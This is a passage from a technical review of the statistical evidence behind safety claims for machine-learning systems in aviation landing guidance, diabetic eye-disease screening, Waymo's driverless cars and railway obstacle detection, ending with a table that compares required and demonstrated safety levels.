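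Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown networks can fit into existing assurance processes up to level C, for example in classifying runway signs. They consider statistical testing alone insufficient for EASA's objectives, because no finite test can establish that a network is correct for every possible input. Correctness for every input is a stronger requirement than a low error rate, and no known method can meet it for camera images.

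Work on level A remains hypothetical. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) study an imagined system that uses cameras to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They warn that existing standards "may not be adequate" for machine learning. They propose instead a structured argument that the system's specification reflects what its users need, that the system meets this specification, and that it has no unacceptable side effects. The FAA funded the report but has not adopted it as policy.

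### The runway-landing study

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial of the European approach on a real aircraft. In this joint project between Daedalean and the FAA, neural networks find the runway in camera images and estimate its shape and position. Conventional software then calculates where the aircraft is and how to reach the runway.

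How serious an error is depends on who is flying. If the system only advises a pilot in clear daylight, wrong guidance without a warning counts as only a major failure, because the pilot can see the runway, so the guidance function belongs at level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same failure could make it fly into the ground, so the function belongs at level A.

In March 2021 the team flew 18 approaches in Florida over two flights. On the first flight, the system temporarily lost guidance during two approaches. On the second, it gave slightly inaccurate guidance because the runway database contained errors, which no improvement to the network would have prevented. The monitors that should have warned the crew did not exist yet.

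Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well, but 18 approaches provide little evidence about rare failures. Two losses of guidance in 18 approaches give an upper bound of about 31% on the loss rate with 95% confidence, even if all the approaches are independent. At one landing per flight hour, showing that the system meets the airliner limit for major failures would take 300,000 approaches without an unnoticed error. The limits for small aircraft are more lenient, but a limit ten times higher would still take 30,000 approaches.

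The team also checked whether its images covered the operating conditions. It divided each of three position parameters into ten ranges, giving 1,000 boxes, and found images in about 700. Many of the empty boxes represent dangerous positions that pilots avoid, such as a steep approach far to one side. The data also lacked desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the data were not complete enough, which they had expected for a project of this size.

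For the bound itself, they recommend using a large amount of test data and keeping training-set methods as a check for overfitting. The network estimates quantities, so its errors have sizes, and the researchers divide each error by the uncertainty that the network reported. If these scaled errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then with probability 1 − δ,

|true mean error − measured mean error| ≤ √2 × σ × erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √*n*,

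where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. For δ = 10⁻⁸ it is about 4.05. With the deliberately high assumption that σ is 5, limiting the gap to 0.1 takes about 82,000 independent images. Limiting it to 0.01 takes 8.2 million.

This formula bounds the average error, which can be close to zero even if the network often places the runway too far left and equally often too far right. Safety depends on how often a single error is large. The normal distribution also gives an estimate of this frequency, but the researchers found that the real errors departed from it mostly at the extremes, where errors are dangerous.

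A further difficulty is that frames from the same runway are not independent. The bias in the errors on validation images came mostly from runways missing from the training data, so the network may do well on thousands of frames from familiar runways and worse on a new one. For a claim about new runways, the sample size is closer to the number of runways than to the number of frames.

### Eye disease: error rates near 10%

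In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes, 819 of whom had results that could be analysed.

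The program recognised 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity, 95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and cleared 90.7% of patients without it (its specificity, 88.3% to 92.7%). Both results were above the thresholds the researchers had set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the trial did not rule out a true value under the threshold.

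A competing program, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020. *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection of Referrable and Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ipp, Liljenquist and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 95.5% (92.4% to 98.5%) and a specificity of 85.0% (82.6% to 87.4%). EyeArt missed less disease than IDx-DR did in its own trial, but raised more false alarms.

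If a clinic screened 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom had the eye disease that IDx-DR detects, the system would miss about 13 of those 100 and refer about 84 people without the disease, based on the rates from its trial. A train's detector with that miss rate would be useless on its own, but IDx-DR can still do more good than harm in the clinic because of what happens before and after the test.

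Many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye examination they need, and the examination misses many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which eye doctors detected 33% to 73% of cases, as judged by the same kind of reference standard. The program therefore has to improve on an imperfect examination or on no examination.

A specialist examines everyone the program refers, so a false alarm usually leads to an extra appointment rather than unnecessary treatment. Patients with a negative result should come back after a year. The disease usually progresses slowly, so a second test can often catch what the first one missed. If the two tests erred independently, they would together miss under 2% of cases, but the program may well miss the disease in the same eye both times.

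The trials are large enough to support claims of this kind but far too small for stricter ones. IDx-DR's trial included about 200 patients with the disease. Even if the program had recognised them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been 1.5%. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁴ would require 30,000 patients with the disease, which at the same prevalence means enrolling more than 120,000 participants.

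The reference standard was also stronger than in most image benchmarks. Specialists at a reading centre used wider, stereoscopic photographs and three-dimensional scans of the retina, none of which the program received. The trial could therefore reveal errors caused by information missing from the program's own photographs.

### Driverless cars: serious injuries and deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are enough to compare its rates of injury and serious-injury crashes with those of human drivers, but not its rate of fatal crashes. The upper bound on its rate of crashes with serious injury or death is roughly a seventh of the human benchmark, so the conclusion that its cars have fewer such crashes would hold even if the benchmark were several times too high.

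Waymo's record on deaths is consistent both with a car much safer than a human driver and with one no safer. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would have one or none about 20% of the time. If there are no more deaths, Waymo could show an advantage at about 435 million miles. A second death would raise that to about 580 million. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate covers all American roads, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.

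Waymo's American service is not subject to the European Union's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, but it can be compared with it. At an average of 25 miles an hour, the fleet has driven about 11 million hours with one death, which puts the upper bound on its death rate at 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁷ would take about 1.2 billion miles without another death. At the same speed, American drivers average about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is also above the European limit.

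All these figures describe a whole system. A Waymo car combines cameras, radar and lidar, tracks objects over time, and can slow down when uncertainty is high. Its image classifiers could mislabel a pedestrian in thousands of frames a day without causing a crash. Other road users also avoid some of the crashes that the car would otherwise have. Even a flawless classifier would not prevent every crash, such as the fatal one in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind. The crash rate therefore gives no upper bound on the classifier's error, and another manufacturer could not claim the same safety by installing the same classifier in a different car.

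The record shows that a system can have a very low rate of serious harm even though nobody has shown that its classifiers have error rates that low. But whoever approves the first vehicles of a new design has no such record and must rely on other evidence.

### Railways: no approved detector

No railway authority is publicly known to have approved a camera-based obstacle detector as the only lookout on a driverless train on open track. Driverless metros mostly avoid the need for such a detector by keeping people off the line with tunnels, fences and platform doors. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, but on a private line through thinly populated country. That record cannot show how well a detector would work on a line with stations, footpaths and frequent level crossings.

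Gleirscher and colleagues calculate the low hazard rate for six detectors from miss rates that they assumed rather than tested. A railway that wanted approval would first need a set of railway images showing thousands of separate obstacles, which Peleska and colleagues did not have.

Comparing the detector with human drivers might give a more lenient requirement, as it does in medicine. But a train at speed often cannot stop within the distance its driver can see, so a driver who spots every obstacle still hits some. To set a fair standard, a railway would have to measure how often drivers see an obstacle in time to act. Obstacles are rare, so the railway would probably have to stage them, and could then test the detector on the same ones.

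### Required and demonstrated levels

Only some of the requirements in the table are legal limits. Others are thresholds that researchers set for a trial, or benchmarks for comparison.

| Sector and system | Required level | Level shown | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: cruising-altitude advice (Bezzecchi and colleagues) | Level D | No published error rate | Design documents, data and tests under a method agreed with the FAA |
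| Aviation: landing guidance (Balduzzi and colleagues) | Level C as advice, level A if autonomous | Guidance lost on at most 31% of approaches (calculated) | 18 research approaches, two with a temporary loss |
| Medicine: IDx-DR | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 82.5% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) and 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | Trial with 819 analysed patients |
| Medicine: EyeArt | Equivalence to a device already on the market | 95.5% (92.4–98.5%) and 85.0% (82.6–87.4%) | Clinical trial |
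| Road: serious injury or death, Waymo | Human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles | At most 0.029 (calculated) | 271.3 million miles in service |
| Road: deaths, Waymo | EU indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour | At most 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ at 25 miles an hour (calculated) | The same miles, with one death |
| Rail: obstacle detection on open track | 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour | None | Calculations with assumed miss rates |
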